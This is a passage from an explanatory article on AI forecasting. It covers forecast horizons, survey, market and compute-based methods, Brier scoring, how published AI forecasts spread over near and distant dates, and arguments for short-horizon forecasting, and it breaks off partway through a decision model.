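# Short-term and long-term forecasting of artificial intelligence

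## What a forecast horizon is and how AI forecasts are made

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence will be able to do, when, and how it will affect society. It dates to the start of AI research, when attendees at the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s answered a poll about the field's future progress. Today academic survey teams, research non-profits, AI companies and online platforms publish forecasts on subjects ranging from an AI system's test score at the end of the year to the automation of every human job in the next century. Governments and companies can use these forecasts to plan, and AI safety researchers use them to decide which problems to work on first.

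### The forecast horizon

The forecast horizon is the time between the day someone makes a forecast and the date the forecast is about. Forecasts of the same event can have different horizons. A prediction made in December 2026 about December 2030 has a horizon of four years, and the same prediction made in December 2010 would have had a horizon of twenty years.

Forecasters have no agreed line between short and long horizons, as *Long-range forecasting*, a reference entry on the EA Forum discussion site, notes. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda for the field, defines near-term forecasts as those under two years, mid-term as two to five years, and long-term as more than five. These three terms are used in the same way below. *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (Muehlhauser, 2019) reserves "long-range" for ten years or more. The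 psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose studies supply much of the evidence on forecasting skill, used "short-term" for one to two years and "long-term" for, usually, three to five. A four-year forecast is therefore long-term in Tetlock's usage, mid-term in that of Gruetzemacher and colleagues, and not long-range in Muehlhauser's. A claim that long-term forecasts succeed or fail means little unless it specifies a number of years.

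"Near-term" and "long-term" can also refer to more than dates. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) found that writers on the ethics and governance of AI use the labels for four different things: capabilities (whether the AI exists now or would be much more advanced), impacts (whether the effects on society are immediate or far in the future), certainty (writers tend to treat near-term problems as well understood and long-term ones as speculative), and extremity (how much is at stake). All four are matters of degree, and a topic can be near-term on one and long-term on another.

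Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of algorithms already in use. The topic is near-term in capabilities because the systems exist, but long-term in impacts because the injustices the algorithms perpetuate could have lasting and irreversible consequences for inequality. The mismatch can also run the other way, with a large advance in capability forecast for the near future. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave mid-2028, little more than two years away, as the median date for an "Automated Coder". This is the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

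Confusing the four has led people to argue past each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni responded to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that superhuman AI could threaten humanity's existence by citing a survey in which experts did not expect such AI any time soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument does not depend on when such AI arrives. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the dispute between Etzioni and Bostrom as a disagreement over how important and how tractable it is to work on the danger today, which a better forecast of the date would not settle.

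### Milestones and fixed dates

Kokotajlo's forecast is a milestone forecast, which names an event and estimates when it will happen. A fixed-date forecast names a date and estimates what will be true then. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which polls AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), asked for both kinds of forecast about how long a software task an AI model can complete with 80% success. It measured length by the time a skilled person needs. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the milestone forecasts were that a model would manage eight-hour tasks by 2030 for the median expert and by 2028 for the median superforecaster. The fixed-date question asked how long a task the best model would manage by the end of 2026, and the medians were 3.4 and 3.5 hours respectively.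 The best model managed 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and a new model reached three hours and six minutes before it closed.

The question's writer sets the horizon when a forecast is for a fixed date, but if the question asks when a milestone will be reached, the horizon is part of the answer and changes with the forecaster's opinion. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder, for example, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The horizon shrank from almost four years to a little over two, mostly because he changed his mind and only slightly because time had passed.

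A single year is also a poor summary of a milestone forecast, because the forecast spreads probability over many horizons. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), defined as unaided machines that accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Assuming that science continues without major disruption, the combined forecast was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047, about four and twenty-four years ahead. The forecast is therefore partly mid-term and mostly long-term, and quoting only the median leaves out the mid-term part.

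The form of a question affects the forecast even when the subject stays the same. Half of the respondents received probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take for HLMI to become that likely. The other half received dates, usually ten, twenty and fifty years ahead, and estimated the probability of HLMI by each date. The two groups should have given roughly the same forecast, but the first put a 50% chance of HLMI at 17 years and the second at 34.

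Some milestone forecasts are conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if something else is true. The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The panel's definition of AGI was a commercial system that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If most panelists do agree by then, the median forecast is a 25% chance that they will do so by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5).

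The eight-hour figure above is a task time horizon, which is different from a forecast horizon. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, maintains this measure, and *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains how it is calculated. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete a range of tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success varies with that time. The task time horizon is the task length at which the chance falls to a chosen threshold, usually 50%. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour task is one that a capable newcomer to a project could finish in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might be faster. A task time horizon describes a model that exists now. A forecast made today that the task time horizon will reach eight hours in 2030 has a forecast horizon of about four years. The measure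 appears often in AI forecasts because it has grown quickly, although Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the underlying capabilities are getting harder to measure.

### Four ways of making a forecast

Forecasting methods are broadly either judgmental, based on collected opinions, or statistical, based on data. Scenarios, which describe possible futures for planning, are neither. Most published AI forecasts use one of four methods.

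Expert surveys ask people who know the technology. Grace and colleagues got answers from 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Each gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. Grace and colleagues concede that the respondents are not experts in forecasting AI. Small changes in the wording of a question can also change their answers a lot. When asked when machines could do every occupation, rather than every task, respondents gave a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years later than the figure for HLMI.

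Tournaments and prediction markets reward accuracy. In a tournament, many people answer the same questions and are scored once the outcomes are known. In a market, they trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a probability. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, the median date for the first "general AI system" moved from 2062 in 2020 to 2032 in April 2026. Such platforms react to news faster than annual surveys do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, describes two weaknesses at long horizons. Bettors' money is tied up until the question settles. Platforms also need concrete criteria for "AGI", which make the target narrower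 and easier to reach than the one survey respondents have in mind, so platform forecasts probably give earlier dates.

Trend extrapolation extends a measured past trend into the future. In the 1995 edition of their AI textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Garry Kasparov in 1997. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the difficulty is finding a measure that has enough past data and is also useful to decision-makers. Chess ratings had enough data and directly measured the ability people were curious about, but general intelligence has no such rating. The method also assumes that the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a breakthrough or a stall.

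Models built on computing power are meant to represent what drives AI progress. Forecasters estimate how much computation a given level of AI would need, project how much developers will be able to afford as chips and algorithms improve and budgets grow, and find the date when developers can afford the required amount. Ajeya Cotra's "Biological Anchors" report of 2020, the most influential of these models, based its requirement on estimates of the computation a human brain performs and arrived at a median of around 2050. Those estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and Sarma and colleagues note that modest changes to the biological inputs can move the forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project has instead used METR's task time horizons to set the requirement for its Automated Coder. The case for models of this general kind goes back at least to *Modeling Progress in AI* (Brundage, 2015),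 which urged forecasters to represent hardware, software and human research effort explicitly instead of asking only for the date of "human-level AI". Brundage thought that a model of the order in which tasks become automatable would be useful even without dates.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked specialists which methods and questions deserved the most work. They used a Delphi study, which questions experts in rounds and shows them a summary of the answers between rounds. Of the 32 people they invited, 15 took part and 12 rated the resulting list from 1 to 5 for importance and feasibility. The experts rated combinations of statistics and judgement the most important method, at 4.52. Extrapolation scored 4.07 for importance, prediction markets 3.18 and tournaments 2.99. The question of how effective long-term forecasting of AI can be scored 4.10 for importance and 2.13 for feasibility,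 the lowest feasibility score of any question on the list. Only nine experts scored that question, and nobody had told them how many years "long term" meant, so the result shows little more than opinion in a small field in 2020.

### Resolution, calibration and the Brier score

Resolution means judging a forecast right or wrong once the outcome is clear, and it depends on how the forecast is worded. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use by 1988, which nobody can resolve because it never specified how accurate "reliable" forecasts had to be. The panel question about AGI avoids similar vagueness by letting a majority vote of the panelists decide. Questions with short horizons and public data are much easier to resolve. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* already reports on the previous year's round, in which the median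 forecasts were about right on benchmark scores and too low on the growth of AI revenue.

One resolved forecast is little evidence of how good a forecaster is, because an event with a 70% chance still fails to happen three times in ten. A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so about 70% of the events given a 70% chance take place. Checking calibration takes many resolved forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster's predictions can still be uninformative. For example, someone who says "50%" before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated but gives no help in predicting how any toss will land.

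The Brier score rewards both qualities. For a yes-or-no question it is (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all questions, and lower is better. Suppose someone gives 90% to an event that happens and 70% to another that does not. The first forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, the second scores (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49, and the average is 0.25. Answering 50% to both questions would also have scored 0.25, because the second forecast lost as much relative to 50% as the first gained.

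Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes the chance is *b* but reports *p*, the expected score is (*p* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when *p* equals *b*. For example, a forecaster who believes the chance is 70% expects a score of 0.21 by reporting 70% and 0.30 by reporting 100%. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

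*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) gives Brier scores of 0.081 for superforecasters and 0.101 for GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, on a leaderboard as of October 2025. A forecaster who missed by 28 percentage points on every question would score about 0.08. Comparing Brier scores is fair only between forecasters who answered the same questions, because a low score may just mean that the questions were easy.

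Forecasts with long horizons take longer to score. The first part of the HLMI forecast, a 10% chance by 2027, can be scored at the end of next year. It will score 0.01 if HLMI has not arrived and 0.81 if it has. The 50% chance by 2047 will score 0.25 either way.

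## How published AI forecasts are spread between near and distant dates

Nobody appears to have published a full count of AI forecasts by horizon. The closest substitute is a rough total for one event, the arrival of human-level AI. *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers* (2022) cites an estimate by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, that there were around 1,300 public predictions of that event as of 2018. This figure combines individual statements with survey answers. The only counts that compare near and distant dates are partial ones, of public statements, surveys, research papers and forecasting websites, and their results differ greatly.

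Technology forecasters generally favour near dates. According to Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, most business forecasts of technology look one to five years ahead. They note that forecasts of more than twenty years are so uncommon that at least one study of accuracy discarded them as outliers. Military planners often look further ahead because a major weapons programme can take two decades to get from concept to first use. People who predict human-level AI also look much further ahead than business forecasters.

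### Public statements about human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) contains the best-known count of published AI forecasts. Researchers at the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the 50% year if the forecaster gave one. If someone had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, he used that date unchanged.

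Thirty-four of the 95 predictions (36%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, and Armstrong and Sotala reported that dates in about this range were the most common. They tested two popular explanations for the dates people choose. The first, the "Maes–Garreau law", is that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. The second is that people always put AI about twenty years away because that is soon enough to make their work seem relevant but too late for anyone to prove them wrong during their careers. The cluster of dates fits this explanation, but it would also appear if people honestly thought AI was about twenty years away.

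Armstrong and Sotala also compared expert and non-expert predictions, but AI Impacts later found that they had misread a spreadsheet column, and they accepted the correction. They had reported that the two groups gave similar dates, with 21 of 62 expert predictions and 13 of 33 non-expert ones in the 16-to-25-year range. The misread column recorded how each person had reached a prediction, and "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. That entry covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts, while experts who used a model were counted as non-experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, were in both groups.

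Armstrong then redid the analysis by occupation. Among AGI researchers, 54% of predictions were 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers, 47% among futurists and 13% among everyone else. Occupation seemed to matter, but the groups were small. The predictions made since 2000 came from only 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and six others.

The recalculated figures also weaken the idea that AI is always twenty years away. The favoured range again contained 36% of all predictions, but this time it was about 50% wider. 22% of the predictions were over 75 years ahead.

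Different readings of loose wording can also move the dates. Armstrong's midpoint rule would turn a prediction of AI "within about 100 years" into a date 50 years away. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI predictions dataset* (2015), an edited version of the same collection, instead uses the earliest year by which the person's words imply that AI is more likely than not, which here would be 100 years away. The median date moved from 2030 to 2037 and the mean from 2040 to 2067, because a few people had named very remote dates.

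On this reading, the median prediction was 30 years ahead. The correlation between the year a prediction was made and how many years away it put AI was only 0.13, so later predictors put AI about as far from their own time as earlier ones had. Most of the predictions were made within twenty years of one another, which makes the weak correlation less surprising.

Collections of published AI predictions probably make AI look nearer than most researchers thought it was. Grace (2015) warns in *Update on all the AI predictions* that predictions of early dates are more likely to be published, and that optimists about AGI are more likely to work on it. AI Impacts compared the collected predictions with seven surveys of similar people. About half of the surveys gave later dates than the predictions, and the rest roughly matched them. The overall difference was on the order of a decade.

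### Surveys of researchers

AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015), last updated in January 2024, lists 20 surveys about human-level AI. The table shows 12 of them. The first two simply asked when it would arrive. For the surveys from 2009 onwards, the table gives the date by which respondents put the chance of its arrival at 50%.

| Year | Who answered | Number | Median or combined date | Years ahead |
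|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1972 | AI and computer scientists (Michie) | 67 | 2022 | 50 |
| 2005 | Technology experts (Bainbridge) | 26 | 2085 | 80 |
| 2009 | AGI conference attendees | 21 | 2040 | 31 |
| 2011 | Attendees at a conference on AGI's impacts | 35 | 2050 | 39 |
| 2011–12 | AGI and other AI researchers (Kruel) | 37 | 2035 | about 24 |
| 2013 | Leading AI researchers | 29 | 2040 | 27 |
| 2016 | Authors at two machine learning conferences (Grace) | 352 | 2061 | 45 |
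| 2017 | AI experts (Walsh) | 200 | 2061 | 44 |
| 2018 | Participants from three AI conferences (Gruetzemacher) | 164 | 2074 | 56 |
| 2019 | Authors at two machine learning conferences (GovAI) | 296 | 2059 | 40 |
| 2022 | Authors at two machine learning conferences (Grace) | 461 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | Authors at six AI venues (Grace) | 1,714 | 2047 | 24 |

In a 1972 survey by the computer scientist Donald Michie, fewer than a third of respondents expected human-level AI within 20 years. Almost a third chose 50 years, and the rest thought it would take longer. AI Impacts points out that this conflicts with the common belief that early researchers were wildly optimistic. That belief may come from the people who spoke in public, since the six earliest predictions in the MIRI collection all gave dates less than 30 years away.

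Thirteen surveys in the full list give a date for a 50% chance, and those dates were between about 24 and 56 years away. Only Kruel's interviews and the 2023 survey put the date within 25 years. All 13 are long-term forecasts by any of the usual definitions.

The rows are hard to compare because the questions differ. The 2009 survey asked about passing the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for human in conversation. Kruel asked about AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, which might come before AI that can do everything. Several surveys also drew respondents from AGI conferences, whose attendees are likely to be more optimistic than other researchers.

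Grace's three surveys are easier to compare because they kept the same definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The forecast date for a 50% chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2022 survey. It moved to 2047 in the 2023 survey, after a year in which OpenAI launched ChatGPT and GPT-4. The 2023 survey also covered six publication venues instead of two, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on the answers.

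Forecasts of nearer events changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song. On average, the expected dates moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the 32 moved later.

Most of the 2023 survey's questions were about fairly near events, although the survey is famous for its HLMI date. It asked about 39 specific tasks, and respondents gave all but a handful at least an even chance of becoming feasible within ten years. One exception was installing the electrical wiring in a new home, which they gave an even chance of becoming feasible within 17 years. The HLMI forecast has a very long tail, with the chance not reaching 90% until 2186.

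### All tasks and all jobs

The same surveys included a separate question about machines doing every occupation, or "full automation of labour". The date for a 50% chance of this was 2164 in the 2022 survey and 2116 in the 2023 survey. The 2023 survey's date was 93 years away, compared with 24 years for HLMI.

Respondents in all three of Grace's surveys put full automation more than sixty years after HLMI. This is odd because an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task, they should be able to do every occupation, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. The gap is unlikely to be a fluke, since it appeared in all three surveys. The two forecasts are much closer at the early end. Respondents in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 10% chance of full automation by 2037.

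Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about HLMI and full automation differed, but they describe several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so some of those asked about full automation may have allowed for a catastrophe. The full-automation group also first considered four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have made automation seem harder. People may also have pictured physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks".

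Another possibility is that respondents were thinking about when employers would actually replace people, even though the question told them to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Sarma and colleagues make a similar mistake when they describe the full-automation forecast as requiring economic deployment as well as capability.

No experiment has measured how much of the 69-year gap any of these explanations accounts for. Until one does, there is little reason to treat either 2047 or 2116 as what researchers think and dismiss the other. Both dates are long-term, but a government would plan very differently for each.

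The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 panel gave dates for AGI close to the date that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave for HLMI. Assuming that the panel recognises AGI before 2100, the median superforecaster expected this by 2047 and the median expert by 2050. The panel's definition of AGI is less demanding than that of HLMI on both physical work and cost, so AGI should arrive first. The panel was therefore more cautious than the researchers, because it expected an easier target to be reached at about the same date.

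The assumption also makes AGI look nearer. The experts gave it an 80% chance of being met, so the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% only when the chance under the assumption reaches 62.5% (0.5 ÷ 0.8). That is halfway between their figures for 2050 and 2065, which suggests a date of around 2057. This date is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

Other forecasters expect AGI much sooner. Sarma and colleagues report that prediction markets and models based on computing power put it in the 2030s, and that some leaders of top AI companies expect it within one to four years. Those leaders' forecasts are near-term or mid-term.

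### Research papers that mention the future

Surveys force people to give a date, but researchers rarely offer one when they write about the effects of their own work. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required every paper to include a statement on its broader impact, including "future societal consequences". Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021) read a random sample of 300 of these statements for *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*. Only 31 (10%) gave any idea of when the effects might come, usually just by distinguishing immediate effects from later ones. One, for example, mentioned effects "in the long run".

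In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) analysed all 1,898 of the 2020 NeurIPS statements and found that they averaged only 169 words, with about 10% of papers in effect opting out. Lack of space cannot be the only reason most statements left out dates, because 193 of the 300 that Nanayakkara and colleagues read mentioned who might be affected. A simpler explanation is that the conference's instructions never asked about timing. NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist in 2021, so there is no second year to compare. The 2020 statements are poor evidence that AI researchers prefer near dates, since nine in ten gave no dates.

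Human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, is a more promising place to look because its researchers often describe technologies that do not exist yet. In *Let's Talk Futures*, Sanchez, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched 11 of the field's main journals, conferences and magazines for papers from 2008 to 2023 that used terms such as "the future" or "envision", and kept the 2,621 most cited. Of these, 2,157 (82%) had nothing substantial about the future in the sections the team checked, 259 (10%) mentioned it in passing and 205 (8%) discussed it in depth. Papers that discuss the future probably make up an even smaller share of all influential papers in the field, since the search excluded papers with none of these terms.

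A paper counted as "in depth" if it considered the social, ethical or practical consequences of a technology, even if it was only about next year. Sanchez and colleagues read the 205 papers closely and found that most had short horizons. They cite six exceptions that discuss long-term considerations. Many more referred vaguely to "the long term", and few gave a definite period such as five years or a decade. Sanchez and colleagues blame the short horizons on the habit of starting from a current technology and imagining its next uses.

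### Questions on forecasting websites

Forecasting websites record when people make predictions and when the questions resolve, so the horizons of those predictions are easy to measure. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, by Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, covers all 259 AI questions then on Metaculus. Forty-one asked when something would happen, and only seven of those had resolved. All the resolved yes-or-no questions had horizons of less than a year, with a median of 77 days.

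Those 77 days are not typical of the site as a whole, because questions with short horizons resolve first. Dillon describes the 41 date questions as largely long-horizon, and Metaculus users had given 30 of them less than a 25% chance of having resolved by the time he looked. Metaculus users could forecast distant AI events, but hardly any of those forecasts had been scored.

Rethink Priorities has also counted predictions by horizon on PredictionBook, an older site used by hobbyists. Of 47,548 predictions on all subjects, not just AI, 76% had horizons of less than a year, 15% of one to three years, 6% of three to five years and 3% of more than five years. niplav, a blogger who analysed both sites, likewise found many short horizons and a long tail of distant ones. The PredictionBook count includes only predictions that had resolved in the site's 13 years of data, so it could not include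 a prediction about 2050.

### Examples from 2025 and 2026

The table below lists 15 recent forecasts in order of horizon. It is an illustration rather than a sample, so the number of rows at each distance does not show how published forecasts are distributed. Nine come from the same expert panel. Two of those nine are from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* and concern scores on LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming problems. One row is a general outlook on AI and society, *Artificial Intelligence 2025-2040* (2026). Each horizon is measured from the date the forecast was made, if known, and otherwise from the publication date.

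| Forecast | Source | Published | Target date | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model completes 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% success (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | End of 2026 | 8 months |
| Best score of 14% on the programming test (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute | Around early 2026 | 2026 | About 1 year |
| Eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | 2028 | About 2 years |
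| Automated Coder (Kokotajlo) | AI Futures Project | Early 2026 | Mid-2028 | Just over 2 years |
| AGI (some AI company leaders) | Sarma and colleagues | 2026 | 2027–2030 | 1–4 years |
| Eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | 2030 | About 4 years |
| Best score of 33% on the programming test (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute | Around early 2026 | End of 2030 | About 5 years |
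| AI better than humans at every cognitive task (survey participants) | AI Futures Project | 2025 round | 2030 | About 5 years |
| First "general AI system" (website users) | Metaculus | April 2026 | 2032 | 6 years |
| AGI (markets and computing-power models) | Sarma and colleagues | 2026 | 2030s | 4–13 years |
| AI's importance compared with past technologies | Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | 2040 | 14 years |
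| Outlook on work, government and geopolitics | *Artificial Intelligence 2025-2040* | July 2026 | Up to 2040 | Up to 14 years |
| AI's overall effect on the United States | Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | 2046 | 20 years |
| AGI, if before 2100 (superforecasters) | Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | 2047 | 21 years |
| AGI, if before 2100 (experts) | Forecasting Research Institute | June 2026 | 2050 | 24 years |

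Forecasts in the table put general AI of some kind between one and 24 years away, partly because the definitions differ and partly because the forecasters disagree. Forecasts for nearer dates tend to be more precise. Panelists predicted a test score for the end of 2026, but for 2046 they were asked whether AI's effect would be good or bad.

Counting from the publication date can make a forecast's horizon look shorter than it was. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues came out in a journal in October 2025, so a table based on publication dates would list its 2047 forecast as new and 22 years ahead. The respondents had answered in 2023, when 2047 was 24 years away and much of the progress known by 2025 had not yet happened.

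### Distant dates and descriptions of distant futures

The surveys and public statements mostly support Brundage's complaint that forecasters concentrate on the date of "human-level AI". They contain hundreds of dates for this one event but almost nothing about what life would be like afterwards. This suggests that forecasters often name a distant date but rarely describe the decades that follow it.

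Only 95 of the 257 predictions in the MIRI collection gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala also recognised other kinds of prediction, including plans for building AI and scenarios of what would follow from it, such as the economist Robin Hanson's argument that human-level AI would cause mass unemployment if it were cheap to run and easy to copy. They left these other predictions for later papers, so their count does not show how many described a society decades away.

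Some academic work does describe possible futures. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) reviews 59 computer science papers from the previous decade that used scenario methods, a small number for a field of that size. Outside computer science, *Brace for Impact* (2024) uses rounds of expert questioning to build scenarios of AI and geopolitics up to 2040, the same end date as the outlook in the table. The UK Government's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* sets its scenarios in 2030. Books and essays may well contain longer outlooks, but none of the counts of descriptive work cover them.

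The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel what society will be like at distant dates, as well as about milestones. Experts gave a 35% chance that AI will matter about as much as electricity by 2040, a 24% chance that it will matter as much as agriculture, and an 11% chance that it will be comparable to the rise of humans. Over the next 20 years, 57.5% of them expect AI's effect on the United States to be positive, but 68.4% expect it to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. These forecasts give little information about how people will earn a living or who will control the technology.

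The distinction therefore holds for these sources, but what a reader can learn from them depends on when that reader expects AGI. The median expert on the panel expects it in 2050, ten years after the scenarios and outlooks mentioned here end. Someone who shares that view will find plenty of estimates of when AGI will arrive, but nothing in these works about the world after it. Someone who expects AGI by 2030 can read the same outlooks to 2040 as accounts of its first decade, if their authors also assumed it would arrive that early.

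## The case for forecasting only a few years ahead

Supporters of short horizons argue that forecasters can learn only from questions that resolve soon, and that decision-makers rarely need distant forecasts because they can revise their plans. Some critics add that talk of distant AI distracts from harms AI is causing now. Few who make these arguments want to end long-range forecasting altogether. Some object only to its use in public policy, and others prefer to work on something else.

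### Learning from feedback

People learn to judge well by making many judgements and quickly finding out which were wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein came to agree on this, although Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting the errors of expert intuition and Klein had studied fire commanders and other experts whose intuition worked. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) sets out two conditions for intuitive skill. The environment must be regular enough to contain reliable cues about what will happen, and the person needs long practice with rapid, clear feedback. Nurses who care for newborns can meet both conditions, because infections have early signs and blood tests soon show whether the nurse was right.

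Distant forecasts fail the second condition. Suppose someone makes a set of predictions every January for thirty years. If each set looks one year ahead, the first results arrive in time to improve the other 29 sets, but if each looks twenty years ahead, they can improve only the last ten. The lessons may also be out of date, since a forecaster who finds out in 2026 why a prediction from 2006 failed is learning about a field whose methods have changed.

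Kahneman thought this lack of feedback also makes professionals overconfident. A financial analyst gets plenty of feedback on short-term judgements and gains confidence from it, but feedback on long-term failures is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". The analyst therefore becomes confident about long-term judgements too, without having learned to make them. Similarly, an AI forecaster with a good record of predicting test scores a year ahead could become overconfident in predictions about 2050.

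Good Judgment, a forecasting company that Philip Tetlock co-founded, gives related advice in its summary of Tetlock and Dan Gardner's book *Superforecasting*. It compares learning to forecast with learning to ride a bicycle, where a crash makes failure obvious. It also tells forecasters to skip "cloud-like" questions, on which even sophisticated statistical models do no better than chance. Some questions about next month are cloud-like too, so this second piece of advice is about difficulty rather than how far ahead to forecast.

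The lack of feedback also makes it hard for anyone else to know which forecasters to trust. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this argument to estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Forecasters who cannot fully explain an estimate can usually point to their record instead. But a record of distant forecasts takes decades to build, and if a forecast of extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. A good record on other subjects gives little reason to trust a forecaster on extinction by AI, because it is so unlike them.

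Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the problem with a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another and could earn money by succeeding, but few changed their minds.

Scoring is especially uninformative for rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two forecast different events, each would need to make about a trillion forecasts for the first to have a 95% chance of getting the better Brier score. If they answered the same questions, so that easy and hard questions affected both equally, the number would fall to roughly 80,000, which is still far more than the number of questions about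 distant AI that anyone will ever resolve.

The feedback argument may rule out too much. Kahneman and Klein concluded from Tetlock's research that long-term political forecasting is impossible, but Tetlock usually used "long-term" to mean three to five years. Taken literally, their conclusion would exclude many forecasts that supporters of short horizons want to keep. The need for feedback does not imply any particular cut-off, so a limit of two or five years has to be based on measurements of how accuracy falls as the horizon lengthens.

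There may also be ways around the problem. Kahneman and Klein apply their conditions to intuition, and accept that simple formulas can beat chance in some environments where human intuition fails. Trend extrapolation could therefore work where expert opinion does not. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting one another's forecasts, might avoid the long wait for results. Extinction would still be rare and unlike past events, however. Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing policy on forecasts of extinction risk, but not to such forecasts as academic work.

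### Replacing long forecasts with short ones

Decision-makers may have less use for distant forecasts than they think. A government that makes a plan in 2026 for conditions in 2036 will see new forecasts every year, and by 2035 it can use one that looks just a year ahead. The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen (2018) built a mathematical model in *Prediction* to find out how well these later forecasts can replace an early one.

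In each period of the model, a decision-maker chooses a number *X*, which could be a factory's output or a tax rate. The best choice, *θ*, varies from period to period, and the decision-maker does not know it in advance. The cost in each period is

½(*X*ₙₑw − *θ*)² + ½*α*(*X*ₙₑw − *X*ₒₗd)²

The first part is the penalty for a choice that does not suit current conditions. The second is the penalty for changing course, which grows with *α*. Because the change is squared, moving 200 units at once incurs ten times the penalty of moving 20 units in each of ten periods. This favours long-range forecasts, because early warning allows gradual change.

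In Millner and Heyen's model, the decision-maker receives new forecasts of every future period in each period. They assume that the best choice in one period gives no information about the best choice in another, which lets them vary the accuracy of forecasts at one distance into the future while keeping accuracy at other distances fixed.

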